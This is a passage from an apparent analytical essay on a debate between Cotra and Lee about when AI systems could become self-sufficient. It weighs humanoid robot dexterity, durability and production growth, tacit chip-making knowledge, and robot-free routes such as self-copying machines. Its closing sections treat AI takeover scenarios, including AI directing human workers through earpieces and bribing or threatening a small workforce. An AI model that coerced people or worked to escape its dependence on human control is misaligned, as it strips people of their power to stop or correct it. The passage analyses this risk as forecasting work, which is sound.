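Simon Stringer, who directed a centre for theoretical neuroscience and AI at Oxford, was even more sceptical. In Nautilus' *Westworld Is Strikingly Real* (2016), he said that no one would produce anything at the level of the show's machines "within the next century." But his goal was to build conscious machines by simulating simple animals such as rats and working upwards, and he regarded chatbots that could fool people as a dead end. Today's agents run on the same kind of language models as chatbots, so his choice of route looks mistaken. His forecast could still be right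 for machines that physically pass for people, but AI would not need to do that to be self-sufficient.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

Humanoid robots can walk, dance and pick things up, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make robots useful soon after it arrives, because factories already produce them by the thousand. Lee thinks the hardware falls short, especially in handling objects and lasting long enough to be worth buying.

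One way to separate the two explanations is to have a person control the robot. If it is still clumsy, better AI may not help much. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, on how people teach robots tasks by remote control. Holson reports that the operators feel no force at the wrists and have no sense of touch. They can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and he guesses that they can place things only to within one to three centimetres. This supports Lee, although the controls may cause some of the clumsiness. An AI system could read the robot's sensors directly, which a person with a headset can't do.

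Recent evidence also supports Cotra's view. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's Astra, which wasn't designed to control machines, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connects it to a robotic arm. Painting is a forgiving task, since a slightly misplaced stroke doesn't break anything, but Cotra's view does predict that a general model could work out how to use an unfamiliar body.

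Hands are the hardest part of the body to copy. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks points out that most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he thinks none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work. He also criticises Figure and Tesla for training robots on videos of people at work, because a video doesn't record how hard someone is pressing. Speech recognition also learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers already knew which parts of the sound mattered. As Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summed up his view, nobody has sensors that could record the equivalent data for touch.

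Brooks' company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. His essay is also from 2025, and according to the Hindustan Times article, the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. But the article opens with Reflex, a robot that takes in deliveries at a Brooklyn workshop and has pincers for hands and wheels instead of legs. Collier said other sensors might make up for a poor sense of touch, as lasers and radar do for self-driving cars, whose cameras see less well than people. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something".

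### The motor in the elbow

Lee puts at least as much weight on durability. A person can work for 30 years, and a cut finger heals. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying, however skilful it is. Lee once visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects the need for repairs and human help, along with thin profits, held it back.

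Factories have now used humanoid robots for long enough to provide some evidence. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report, describes a Figure robot that worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months. It loaded 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, far more than a week, but did only that task. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese workshop where 15 humanoids load bearing parts. Each loading takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15, and the robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. At 90 loadings an hour, a 2 per cent failure rate would still mean almost two failures an hour for each robot. The same report puts harder car-making jobs, such as welding or fitting wiring, at least eight years away for humanoids.

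How quickly a robot pays for itself depends heavily on its speed and working hours. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a person who cost $30 an hour. That is 1,000 hours of work. But a robot as slow as the ones in the bearing workshop would do only about 40 per cent as much per hour, so it would need 2,500 hours. If it also worked only as many hours as the BMW robot, it would take 22 months, not counting repairs.

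Manufacturers are working on these weaknesses. According to United Daily News, the Chinese company UBTECH claims that its new Walker S3 can run for up to eight hours at a time, needs 30 seconds for a battery change, and takes 76 per cent less time to repair. Faster repairs don't mean fewer breakdowns, though. Prices have also fallen, with the average Unitree humanoid costing 72 per cent less in 2025 than in 2023, according to Hindustan Times.

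### A machine for 99 per cent of the job

Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines working alongside people. If a robot arm bolted to the floor can do nearly all of a job, a firm can pay someone to carry parts to it, which is cheaper than buying a robot that walks. The firm then expands by adding both arms and workers. Suppose an industry employs a million people, and machines take over 99 per cent of the work. It would need only 10,000 people for the same output, but if output then grew a hundredfold, it would need a million again. The industry would be extremely automated, but it would still stop if its workers died.

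So far, firms have bought machines the way Lee would expect. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and more than 600,000 new installations that year. Humanoids add very little to these totals. Some new machines fall between industrial robots and humanoids. Chip.pl's *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie* (2026) describes robots that prepare parcels for sorting at a Chinese postal centre. They have arms but no legs because they never need to leave the conveyor belt.

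Cotra agrees that specialised machines will automate many tasks, but expects general-purpose robots to do the rest. She compares this to the automation of thinking, where people first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, and later a single kind of model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. Collier had asked who would bother to automate the thousands of obscure parts that go into a chip's supply chain. Cotra answers that nobody would have to automate each one separately if a robot could learn any of them. However, the comparison depends on robots having enough data to learn from. Language models had an enormous amount of text, and robots have no such record of what physical work feels like.

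### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. For example, going from making 10,000 robots a year to 100 million a year is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. That would take about 13 years if output doubled every year, or ten years if it doubled every nine months.

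Humanoid robot output has already passed the starting point. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the earlier figure of 16,000, and Counterpoint Research (2026) predicted in August that shipments would exceed 50,000 in 2026. At that rate, output would double about every seven months. The table shows how long it would take to reach 100 million robots a year from either starting point.

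| Output doubles every | Starting from 10,000 a year | Starting from 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 years | 6 years |
| 9 months | 10 years | 8 years |
| 12 months | 13 years | 11 years |
| 24 months | 27 years | 22 years |

The counts are unreliable. Counterpoint counted about 22,000 robots worldwide for the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gives a lower estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an even higher Chinese claim. But an error of a factor of two moves the forecast by only one doubling. The growth rate matters far more, and industry analysts expect it to slow. IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 shipments in 2030. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, that means doubling every 14 months,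 and at that pace output would reach 100 million a year around 2040. *AI 2027* has a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which would require humanoid output to double about every three months from now on.

Lee said a rapid take-off in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Sales have taken off, but mostly for uses that have little to do with running an industrial economy. More than 60 per cent of the robots that Counterpoint counted in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, together about 4,000 machines. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, with most of the growth in places such as theme parks and shops. Counterpoint still regarded factory and warehouse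 use as proof of concept. Demand for robots that greet visitors could run out long before output reaches 100 million a year, so the growth is weaker evidence for Cotra's view than the totals suggest.

The number of robots needed also depends on how long they last. To keep 100 million at work, factories would have to build 10 million replacements a year if each robot lasted ten years, or 100 million if each lasted one. Lee pointed out that if 1,000 robots were enough, it wouldn't matter if they broke down every week. Replacing them weekly would take 52,000 robots a year, roughly what the world makes now.

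### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Even with good robots, the AI systems would have to know how to run the factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to start making chips again. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from failing.

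Cotra has two answers. The first is that AI companies badly need more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their advanced ones, so it would be profitable to train AI on this knowledge before anyone vanished. The second is that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that automation would be so profitable. He expected that chip plants had already automated most of the routine work, leaving the repairs and unexpected faults that require experience.

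The expertise that makes the work hard to automate also makes automating it valuable, so Cotra is probably right that companies will try. Her hope for trial and error is less convincing. Agents learn fastest when a failed attempt takes little time and material and a computer can detect the failure at once, as in the Bun port. In a chip plant with no people left, each failure would use up materials and time while the chips running the AI systems continued to wear out.

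### Routes without robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoids. Cotra can imagine that AI systems far more intelligent than people could direct humans and robots in laboratory experiments and eventually develop tiny machines that copy themselves. These might be partly biological and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as bacteria do. With such machines, AI could become self-sufficient without the mines, the chip plants or the 13 doublings. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability.

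Lee doesn't rule it out, and he thinks a clever enough AI would probably find some way to do without people. But he compares the human body to a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet no engineer can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Hands that heal themselves may require a technology unlike steel and plastic, and developing it could take decades. Cotra and Lee disagree about how much intelligence can speed up discovery, and robot sales can't settle that question. If Cotra's second route is possible, the number of humanoids could stay low until shortly before people became unnecessary.

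### How many people it would take

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may be more useful to governments. She asked Lee about an AI population that depends on a thousand people without special skills, who would wear cameras and earpieces while AI told them what to do with their hands. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. An AI model could make all the important decisions for a whole society while people carried out its instructions, though he hoped they wouldn't accept this. Luna already watches its clerks through cameras and sends them instructions, which Felix sometimes ignores.

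But Lee thought a thousand people would be far too few, and suggested tens of millions. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and do the 1 per cent of mining that machines can't. They also have to be in the right places. If the chips require a material from a mine in Chile, a worker in Taiwan can't help. Cotra thought that with millions of robots, only thousands of people might be needed.

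Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. Lee estimates that an AI-run society would need about as many, so he expects AI to take over decisions long before the number of necessary workers falls far. Cotra wants researchers to replace these guesses with a count. She would like to know how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. Researchers would map everything that AI depends on, from chip plants to power stations, record which steps people still do, and repeat the exercise as automation spreads.

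The number of people an AI system needs matters because workers can refuse. A system that depended on 10 million people in dozens of countries would have to keep most of them willing to work, which gives them the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If it needed only a thousand, it could bribe or threaten them, or find a thousand volunteers. Their skills matter too. A thousand irreplaceable chip engineers might still stop the system by walking out, but people who only follow instructions through an earpiece would have much less power, because the system could hire someone else.
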